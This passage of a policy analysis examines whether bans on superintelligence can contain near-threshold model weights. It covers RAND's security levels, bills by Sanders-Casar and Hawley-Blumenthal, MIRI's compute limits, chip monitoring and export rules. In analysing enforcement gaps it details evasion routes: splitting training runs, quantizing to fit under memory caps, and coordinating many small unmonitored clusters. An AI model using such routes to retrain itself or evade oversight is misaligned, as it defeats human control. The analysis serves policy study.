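Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in July that distillation cannot give China capabilities equal to those of the United States but "can bring the Chinese frontier to within a few months of the US frontier". The tests described earlier show lags of about that length, but they can't show how much of the catching up is due to distillation. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much Chinese developers gain by following closely combines distillation with the effects of picking up American ideas and copying proven methods. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2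 was only 3.4 months behind on one index, was not among the developers Anthropic accused in February. It may have distilled American models without getting caught or stayed close by other means.

If Amodei is right, a ban that let companies go on selling access to near-threshold models would help distillers get close to the threshold. A laboratory could prevent this by using its best model only internally, where outsiders can't query it, but the weights would still be worth stealing.

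### RAND's five security levels

To work out what it would take to protect weights, RAND interviewed 32 people from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels (SL), each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the level below. Every level includes the measures of the lower ones.

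| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Very few people with access, software that makes copying the weights harder, two independent layers of security |
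| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the file. At 1 gigabit per second, Kimi K3's 11.2 trillion bits would leave a building in about three hours. If the hardware allowed only 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take

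11.2 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 11.2 million seconds, or about 130 days,

and the security staff would have much longer to notice. The same line could carry about 125,000 characters of plain text per second. If each user received 200 characters per second, it could serve around 600 people at a time, which might be enough for a research team but not for a public service. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little against thieves and a lot of harm to legitimate use.

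The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 is therefore a rough compromise between expert opinions, and nobody has tested it by building a facility that meets it and attacking it.

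### How long the highest level would take

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that some of the work might take years. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a government programme of two to three years and writes that no existing facility can run frontier AI at full use while protecting it from the most capable states. Full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Companies are unlikely to build them on their own, because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft and would fall behind competitors who spent less on security.

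Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a more detailed plan in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March. Their non-profit group wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They concentrate on buildings, chips and staff vetting because nobody can add these quickly once the need becomes urgent. A laboratory that had made none of these preparations would need much longer than six months.

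Thiergart and colleagues' design has no connection to outside networks. The weights sit in separate enclosures, each within a single building, that run only approved code. Any large transfer has to go by encrypted physical media. This could prevent companies from training a model across several sites, as they do now. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

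Thiergart and colleagues expect the main user to be a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, which is roughly the position of a company with a near-threshold model. Such a company may lose less from isolation than one would today, because they expect much more of a model's value to come by then from research inside the company and less from serving customers. But the target of 2028 or 2029 is a goal, not a forecast, and a near-threshold model might arrive earlier.

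### Where the laboratories stand

Laboratories do not publish where they stand on RAND's scale, according to *Security*, a talk by the SL5 draft's lead author that is available from the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. RAND recommends ending this practice at SL2.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which should make the company's weights highly secure against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard does not cover attacks that a state designs for one target. Its aims are close to those of RAND's SL3, although the assessment criticises Anthropic for not setting a measurable goal. The assessment predates Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy in February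 2026.

Other companies promised less. Nevo points out that in their 2025 frameworks, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI didn't commit to specific security measures for a comparable danger. Both may have improved since. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed to the SL5 draft, which shows they take the problem seriously but not that their companies have solved it.

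On this evidence, the leading laboratories are probably around SL2 or SL3. They may be able to keep out most criminals, but a state that made stealing a particular model a top priority would probably succeed.

### Why the known cases understate the risk

If that is right, the lack of any confirmed theft may mean that victims do not know about a theft or have chosen not to disclose it. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads, although he was an employee using his own account, and OpenAI kept its breach from the public for 15 months. RAND notes that the most persistent attackers usually stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

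A lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe, though this doesn't mean that a state has already stolen a leading model.

A ban that depends on security also needs every laboratory with a near-threshold model to succeed every year. Suppose there are five such laboratories, and each has a 5% chance per year of losing its weights. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft is

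1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%.

If all five laboratories reduced their yearly risk to 1%, the combined risk of theft would be 14%. If only four did and the fifth had a yearly risk of 20%, it would be 55%, slightly worse than before anyone improved. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that thefts are independent, but one careless laboratory can cancel out the others' improvements. This is a reason to set a legal minimum standard of security for all of them.

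### A copy held by one state

The objection to a ban at the threshold assumes that many actors will have copies. A state that steals a model has good reason not to share it, since publishing the model would give it to the state's rivals and might reveal how the theft was done. If the state kept the model to itself, other governments would have one more actor to worry about instead of thousands. If they knew about the theft, they could watch that state's data centres, negotiate with it or threaten it.

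That one actor would be far more capable than a typical downloader, though. Most people with a copy of Kimi K3 can't run it, whereas a major state could probably gather the chips and researchers to complete even a fairly large remaining step. Amodei argues that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A stolen near-threshold model could save such a government most of the training.

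Criminals and disgruntled employees have less reason to keep a model to themselves, and the people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu gave the weights away. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale.

Even a state might not keep its copy secret for long. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. In 2017, for instance, WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools.

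## What the texts of proposed bans say about models below the threshold

A law that forbids only finished superintelligence would let developers keep publishing every model short of it. The more detailed proposals seem to be written to prevent this. A bill in the US Congress would restrict models with certain dangerous abilities as well as superintelligence, and MIRI's draft agreement would stop training runs long before anyone got close to superintelligence.

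### Models that someone could "easily" modify

On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, the ban would cover any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. It would also cover systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

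The words "can easily be modified" could bring near-threshold models under the ban. Suppose a laboratory has a model that beats people at nearly everything but is poor at planning long experiments, and another month of training would probably fix this. Under the summary's wording, the model would already count as superintelligence, so developing or deploying it would be a crime. If the law covered only systems that already had the banned abilities, the laboratory could publish the model. The summary's wording would also cover a model that lacked only knowledge of a subject its developer had filtered out.

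In the summary, the phrase applies only to the test of human performance. A system that could disempower humanity only after some retraining would not be covered by the part of the definition about disempowering humanity. It would probably still be covered by the test of human performance, since overthrowing a government takes a broad range of abilities.

It is harder to say how much effort counts as easy. The s1 experiment cost about $14 in chip time, which is easy for anyone who has the weights. The stage that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 cost $294,000, which is easy for a company but out of reach for most individuals. An equivalent stage for a model the size of Grok 4 would require 2,100 H100s for a year, and chips in that quantity are worth about $66 million. A major state could manage that without difficulty. A court could also compare the effort with the cost of building the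 model from scratch, in which case even the stage for a Grok 4-sized model might count as easy.

American gun law uses a similar phrase, treating a weapon as a machine gun if somebody can "readily" restore it to automatic fire. Judges have had to decide how many hours of work, and with what tools, still count as "readily". Courts can learn from other guns of the same type that people have restored, but no one has yet turned a model into a superintelligence, so a court would have no earlier cases to consult.

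The date on which a model is judged also matters, because a model can become much easier to improve months after its release, as happened with Llama 3.1 405B. If a law counts only the methods known on the day of release, a developer can legally publish a model that becomes easy to convert a year later. Counting later methods would give regulators more power over old copies, but people who downloaded a legal model could then find themselves holding an illegal one because someone else published a new method.

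The word "modified" is also vague. Retraining a model clearly modifies it, but running the same weights with better software or a hundred times more chips may not, even though either could take the model across the threshold.

Proving a violation would be hard because the surest way to show that a model can easily become superintelligent is to make it superintelligent, which the law forbids. A regulator would have to train the model part of the way and extrapolate, or rely on tests like OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Scores can jump late in training, as DeepSeek's did, so an extrapolation from the early steps could be badly wrong.

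Despite these problems, the phrase answers the objection more directly than anything else in the proposals discussed here. It puts the legal line where the remaining step becomes small, even if nobody can say exactly where that is.

### How the definition changed

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence differently from the first summary, as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or one able to destroy or disempower humanity.

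The new wording sets a higher threshold because a system must exceed human performance instead of matching it, and must do so in most domains instead of a broad range. Some people would argue that current models already match humans across a broad range of tasks. If so, everyone holding a large open model would have had a banned system under the first summary. The later definition still sets a much lower threshold than the one attached to the October 2025 Statement, under which AI must outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

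The press release also leaves out the words "easily be modified". So do the descriptions of the bill's definition in Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This doesn't prove that Sanders and Casar deleted the phrase from the bill, because press releases and news stories shorten legal definitions, often by cutting qualifying clauses.

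### Precursor characteristics

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced covers weaker models in another way. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. According to The Standard, the bill would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence.

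Testing for a list of abilities is easier than guessing what a model might become. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that a developer can measure fairly well how much a model helps with biological weapons. But some items on the list are very broad. The capacity to deceive humans arguably includes being able to write a convincing lie, which would cover most of the chatbots people use today. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he presumably means something narrower.

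Self-modification is the most important item on the list here. A closed model cannot change its own weights unless its developer gives it access. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can ask the model to write a program that retrains a copy of itself, and let it run the program. A model that is good at programming could therefore become capable of self-modification on the day of its release. If the enforcing department took this view, the rule would in effect limit the publication of capable models, although nothing in the list refers to publication.

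Casar clearly wants to stop models that can do AI research. In the press release, he promises to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he also told journalists the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human input. A near-threshold model would very probably have this ability, so a strict ban on that ability would stop most of the models the objection is about before anybody could copy them.

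How strict the ban would be is less clear. Roll Call describes it as a ban on systems that display the characteristics, whereas Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* refers to restrictions on certain systems. According to Stan, the bill's official section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. A ban would keep a self-modifying model from being published, but a duty to watch for warning signs would do so only if officials acted on them in time.

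### The pause and what follows it

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Until then, according to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year.

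The ban on modification would apply to someone who had downloaded a copy of a covered model and wanted to improve it, as well as to the company that built it. Running the copy would apparently stay legal. The pause would therefore prohibit retraining, the most obvious way to bring a model above the threshold, but it would not stop someone with a copy from running many more as researchers.

Few open models seem large enough to be covered. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is covered. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro is 9.7 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, and its estimates for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 are about half that or less. Llama 3.1 is also the oldest and weakest of the four. Someone in the United States with copies of these models could not legally fine-tune Llama 3.1 but could retrain the better Chinese models.

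Retraining could push a model over the line. If a holder of V4-Pro added a stage like R1's, worth 5.3% of the training so far, the total would be

9.7 × 10²⁴ × 1.053 = 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The model would then be a covered system if the law adds the holder's training compute to DeepSeek's. If the law counts each party's training separately, the holder's total of about 5 × 10²³ FLOP would be far below the limit. The combined total would also be hard to verify, because Epoch's estimates are not accurate to within a few per cent and DeepSeek's own records are in China.

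After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that it would also have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before public deployment. According to Tom's Guide, companies would need authorisation to distribute such models too. Posting weights on Hugging Face is distribution in the ordinary sense of the word, so the department could probably refuse to let a developer publish them. Officials who have not yet been appointed would decide whether to approve open releases and under what conditions.

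The bill's ban on superintelligence covers acquiring and distributing it, and the department would supervise the destruction of any that already existed. According to Tom's Guide, the department could also order people to disconnect potentially dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or disable them. Such an order would work well against a company that runs a model on its own servers, but if thousands of people had downloaded the model, the order would reach only the holders the department could identify.

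The first summary does not mention open-weight models, copies already in circulation or protection against theft. It calls for rules that ensure "safe and secure development and deployment", under which the department could require something like RAND's SL3 or SL4. The September press release repeats this wording and adds no detail. If the department took two years to write the rules, laboratories would choose their own security standards during that time for models they had already trained.

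People who recklessly violate certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. But these penalties apply in the United States, while most of the capable open models come from China. Sanders and Casar's proposal would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

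The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee when Tom's Guide described the proposal later that autumn. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times, described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence. The bill is therefore better evidence of its drafters' concerns than of what American law will soon require.

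### MIRI's limits on training

MIRI's draft agreement from November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. About 80 H100 chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at 40% of their top speed. A model trained with so little computing power is probably far short of superintelligence, so developers who obeyed the limit would have no near-superintelligent model to publish or lose.

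Several released models already exceed the agreement's training limit. MIRI's paper puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit, and V4-Pro is at almost ten times the limit. The agreement would let people keep using existing models. If governments adopted it today, the copies of these models on private machines would be stronger than any new model a company could legally train, at least until the limit changed. The rules for retraining existing models would then matter as much as the rules for training new ones.

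The draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. R1's added stage took 147,000 chip-hours, and at 40% of an H100's top speed this comes to

147,000 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP,

or about twice the limit. The limit would have prohibited a repetition of R1's training, though perhaps only just. In reinforcement learning, much of the chip time goes into having the model write answers, and an inspector who left that out would get a smaller number.

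Fine-tuning on a few good examples would go unnoticed. The s1 experiment took 7 chip-hours, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is a thousandth of the level at which monitoring begins. The monitoring threshold is deliberately set well above that, since a rule strict enough to catch s1 would also catch students and small businesses. Leaving such small runs unmonitored is also fairly safe with today's models, which are far from superintelligence. But if a model were already close to superintelligence, a run as small as s1 might be enough to get it there, and no practical limit on training would prevent that.

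A holder could also try to split a large training run into many small ones. Ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same weights would each be below the limit for post-training but add up to nearly 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have to add up all the training that a set of weights had received, no matter who did it.

A fixed limit gets weaker as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 3 a year, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes

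10²⁴ × 3⁵ = 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

today, about half of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. MIRI therefore proposes to restrict research as well. The restrictions would cover work on better ways to train frontier models, and also work that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training on scattered or consumer hardware. Those are the methods that a small holder of a copied model would most need.

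MIRI's draft does more than the American bill to keep near-threshold models from being built, but it relies on early adoption. If governments signed it after somebody had published such a model, the remaining step to superintelligence might take less compute than the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP.

### A bill that regulates release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill in September 2025 that would set rules for releasing AI systems without banning them. The bill, S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Department of Energy set up a programme within 90 days to test advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reports that developers who did not comply would pay at least a million dollars a day. It lists the bill's referral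 to the Senate commerce committee on 29 September 2025 as the latest action.

S. 2938 counts open release as deployment, so a developer who published weights would have the same duties as one who sold access through a server. This closes a loophole, because a law written for paid services might not apply to someone who gives the weights away. It also requires the test to come before the weights are published, which nobody can reverse.

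The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also covers superintelligence. According to a summary by Congress Docket, its definition includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would have to work on options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". Within 360 days of the law taking effect, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The bill doesn't contain a ban, but this process could lead to one.

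Its weakness is that it defines a system as advanced only above 10²⁶ operations. The table compares this threshold with the limits in the other two proposals, using MIRI's figure for R1 and Epoch AI's estimates for the rest.

| Model | Training (FLOP) | MIRI's limit (10²⁴) | Sanders and Casar's pause (10²⁵) | S. 2938 (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
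| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above | Above |

Under S. 2938, DeepSeek could have published V4-Pro in the United States without any test, even though the model's training compute was within a factor of eleven of the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Unless Congress approved a different definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy, the rule on open release would apply only to models much larger than these two, and developers would have a reason to use better methods or distillation to stay just below the threshold.

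The table below shows how each text treats models that come before superintelligence. The entries for the Sanders and Casar bill as introduced come from press accounts.

| Text | What it bans, and from what point | Weaker models | Existing copies | Open release and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence, until there is scientific consensus and public support | Silent | Silent | Silent on both |
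| Sanders and Casar, first summary | AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to; AI able to disempower humanity | Pause on advanced AI until a regulator has set rules | Silent, except for the destruction of superintelligence | Silent on open release; "secure development" without details |
| Sanders and Casar, bill as introduced | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Limits on precursor characteristics; pause from 10²⁵ operations, then charters | No modification of covered models during the pause; department can order systems disabled | Distribution of advanced models needs authorisation |
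| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training above 10²³ | Monitoring from 10²² FLOP; limits on research | Use allowed, large-scale retraining prohibited | No new models above the limit to publish or steal |
| S. 2938 | No ban | Federal testing above 10²⁶ operations | Testing comes too late for weights already published | Open release counts as deployment |

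## What enforcement studies show about containing copies already released

MIRI does not expect its draft agreement to recover released weights. It says that preventing people from using them is "not feasible", but that governments can prevent large modifications. On this view, a ban could let copies circulate as long as it controlled the chips needed to improve them.

Chips are much easier to control than files because they can't be sent over the internet and few companies can make them. According to MIRI, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Netherlands' ASML builds one of the essential machines. Inspectors at a few factories could register almost every new AI chip before it reached a buyer, although China is developing its own supply chain. Chips already sold are harder to control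 because someone has to find them first.

### Finding the chips

MIRI's plan starts with the largest clusters (groups of connected chips). Owners would have to report them, and governments would check the reports against sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews with people who build data centres.

The table shows when MIRI expects governments to have registered the clusters above each size. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. The power figures leave out cooling. The last column shows how long a cluster running at 40% of top speed would take to perform 10²³ FLOP, the draft's limit for further training of an existing model.

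| Cluster size (H100s) | Power | Larger clusters registered by | Time to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Day 1 | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Day 10 | 3 days |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | Day 100 | 29 days |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | Year 2 | 181 days |

Most chips are in large clusters, so governments could register most of the world's computing power quickly, but small clusters would take much longer. A cluster of just under 100 chips could pass the limit for further training in about a month and might go unregistered for two years. In that time it could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 25 times the limit. The draft gives countries only 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which is far more optimistic than MIRI's own timetable.

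Satellites and electricity records are no use for finding a cluster of 16 chips. For clusters that small, MIRI's proposal relies on mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand in their chips, sting operations and surveillance of the black market. The first two work on honest owners, but someone who wants to build a superintelligence in secret is unlikely to report the chips or sell them to the government. MIRI estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16, although many of these chips are probably in larger data centres that are easier to find.

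The draft also allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but normally no more than 20 a year per country. The executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, must agree to each inspection. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, including one to check whether it was retraining a stolen model.

### Telling training from inference

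After finding a cluster, inspectors must determine what it is doing. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run one. MIRI suggests connecting a cluster's chips with slow cables, so that it could still run a model for users but could hardly train one. Inspectors could also measure power and network traffic, or ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun some to check whether the results match.

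Small rounding differences can change a model's output when a job is repeated, even if the operator is honest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) analyses exact repetition of inference along with other methods. It groups them into methods built into the chips, methods that use separate equipment and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. An operator who defeats one kind might still be caught by another. But the study covers rules for large-scale AI, so it is less useful for dealing with a holder who has 16 chips in a workshop.

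Much of the technology isn't ready. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that ideal on-chip controls, able to withstand a state trying to cheat without getting caught, would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might take only months. In late 2025 MIRI knew of no significant progress since then. Until such controls exist, either inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be off. MIRI also considered updating the chips' basic software so that they report their location, but an owner could refuse the update, and a state could probably defeat the location reporting.

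A copied model makes the inspectors' job harder because its pre-training is already finished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses limits on pre-training as a stand-in for the rules governments might agree on. Inspectors who looked only for large pre-training runs would miss someone training a copy further. They might also miss reinforcement learning, since much of it looks like ordinary inference. Several clusters could generate answers and send them as plain text to another cluster that updates the weights, and slow connections between them would do little to prevent this.

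### What 16 chips can do to a copy

MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at top speed, so 16 of them at 40% perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 2 × 10²³ a year.

They would pass 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about 18 days and reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for new models, in about five years. MIRI assumes faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% utilization, which shortens these times to 7.3 days and two years. It concludes that an illegal training run on unmonitored chips would be somewhat impractical.

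This is reasonable for a new model, but the limit for retraining an existing one is ten times lower. Sixteen chips would reach that limit in six months, or in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions. In a year they could do about as much computing as it took to turn DeepSeek's base model into R1. Retraining on that scale would be illegal under the draft, but nobody would be monitoring the cluster.

The cap gives much better protection for larger models. An added stage worth 5.3% of the original training would take 16 H100s about 17 years for a model like GPT-5 and about 130 years for one like Grok 4. But training in the s1 experiment took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the cap permits. The cap therefore stops a holder only if they need a lot more training.

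Memory is a further obstacle for the holder. The usual method of retraining needs about 16 bytes per weight, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, so the largest model they can fully retrain has

1,280 billion bytes ÷ 16 bytes = 80 billion weights.

DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. To retrain a model that large on 16 chips, someone with a copy would have to train a small set of additional weights rather than the whole model, or keep some of the data in ordinary memory, which is slower. Repeating R1's added training stage on those chips would probably take much longer than a year, if it worked at all.

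A group might try to get around the cap by connecting many small clusters. About 130 clusters of 16 chips could perform the added stage for a Grok 4-sized model in a year. The draft covers this case by counting chips as one cluster if they work on a job together, even in different buildings. It also forbids owners from moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

Slow connections would hinder such a group more than the legal definition would. Suppose the clusters train a model of 80 billion weights and exchange a complete update after every step, with 16 bits for each weight. Over a line of 1 gigabit per second, one exchange takes

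80 billion weights × 16 bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 1,280 seconds,

or about 21 minutes. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, so the exchanges alone would take 154 days. A larger model would take proportionally longer. Researchers can reduce the delay by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often, though MIRI's draft would restrict research on such methods.

Clusters that work separately are harder to stop. A hundred groups could each test a different training method on their own copy and send the others a short message when something worked, which wouldn't require a fast connection. The draft prohibits this research, but each cluster would be small enough to escape monitoring, so a regulator would have to discover what the groups were telling each other.

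### Running a copy below the cap

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. At 80 gigabytes per H100, it takes 18 of them just to hold the weights, two more than the cap allows. But Nvidia also sells the H200, which has about the same computing power and 141 gigabytes of memory. A dozen of these have

12 × 141 = 1,692 gigabytes,

which is enough for the weights and some of the text the model is working on. In computing power they count as only 12 H100-equivalents. If the cap counted nothing else, anyone who could afford a dozen H200s could run Kimi K3 without monitoring.

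MIRI's formal definition covers any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, so nobody could have more than nine H200s unmonitored. However, MIRI's appendix on locating chips repeats the definition with only the computing power limit. A government that copied this shorter version into law would leave a dozen H200s unmonitored, because they exceed only the memory limit.

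Even the full definition leaves little margin. Compressing Kimi K3 from 4 bits per weight to 3 would shrink it to 1.05 terabytes, which is under the limit, though it would probably lose some quality. R1 takes 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, about half of what the draft allows. A holder can also keep some weights in ordinary computer memory, which the definition doesn't count, and accept slower answers.

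A near-threshold model might be much larger than Kimi K3. One with three times as many weights would need 53 H100s at 4 bits per weight. That is well above the cap, but MIRI expects registration in that range to take up to two years.

A copy on a dozen chips would serve few requests at a time, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. This hardly matters while models are safe to run. If a copy could do AI research by itself, though, each small cluster would do the work of a small research team day and night, and the draft doesn't limit the number of separate clusters. AI companies check how customers use their models, for example to catch people trying to make biological weapons, but nobody does this for a model on a private machine.

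### Hosts, clouds and export rules

Governments can also pressure the companies that publish, host, rent out or use models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is released, but only if governments apply them "at the right chokepoints".

Export controls have worked quickly on closed models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that somebody had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According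 to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. A similar requirement could only stop the developer of an open-weight model from distributing more copies.

Hosting platforms can take a published model down, but they would also have to find its altered versions. Just Security reports that developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. A platform could remove the original and the versions labelled as derived from it in a day and still miss many unlabelled ones.

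Pressure on commercial users would have a larger effect on how many people use a model. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Most of those customers probably never download any weights. If a government prohibited a model, law-abiding hosts would stop offering it and most of its users would switch to another. This might also discourage later releases, because Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the products and services around them, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026).

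These measures remove a model from lawful commerce, which is valuable if the aim is to reduce ordinary misuse or deprive a developer of income. They don't take the file away from a determined holder, who doesn't need customers to keep using it. The objection to a ban at the threshold is mainly about such holders.

Cloud providers matter more because many holders own too few chips and would have to rent. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American chips could apparently rent them for years in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that renting out computing power was not subject to the export rules.

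In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the rule adds up linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips among several connected buildings. MIRI's draft counts an H100 as 15,824 of these units, which puts the threshold at

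12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

The rule's threshold of 758 H100s is 47 times MIRI's cap. Running at 40% of top speed, that many chips perform about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for the whole training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A Chinese company could stay below the threshold and still add a training stage like R1's to a model the size of GPT-5 in under five months. The rule was a response to competition with China, and it does not restrict how much computing power an American or French holder of a copy can rent.

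US export controls may lead cloud providers to collect information needed to enforce a ban. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), providers may have to find out who their customers' customers are and how they use the computing power. A provider with this information would be more likely to notice someone retraining a copied model. It could then end the rental at once, which is not possible when the person holding the copy owns the chips.

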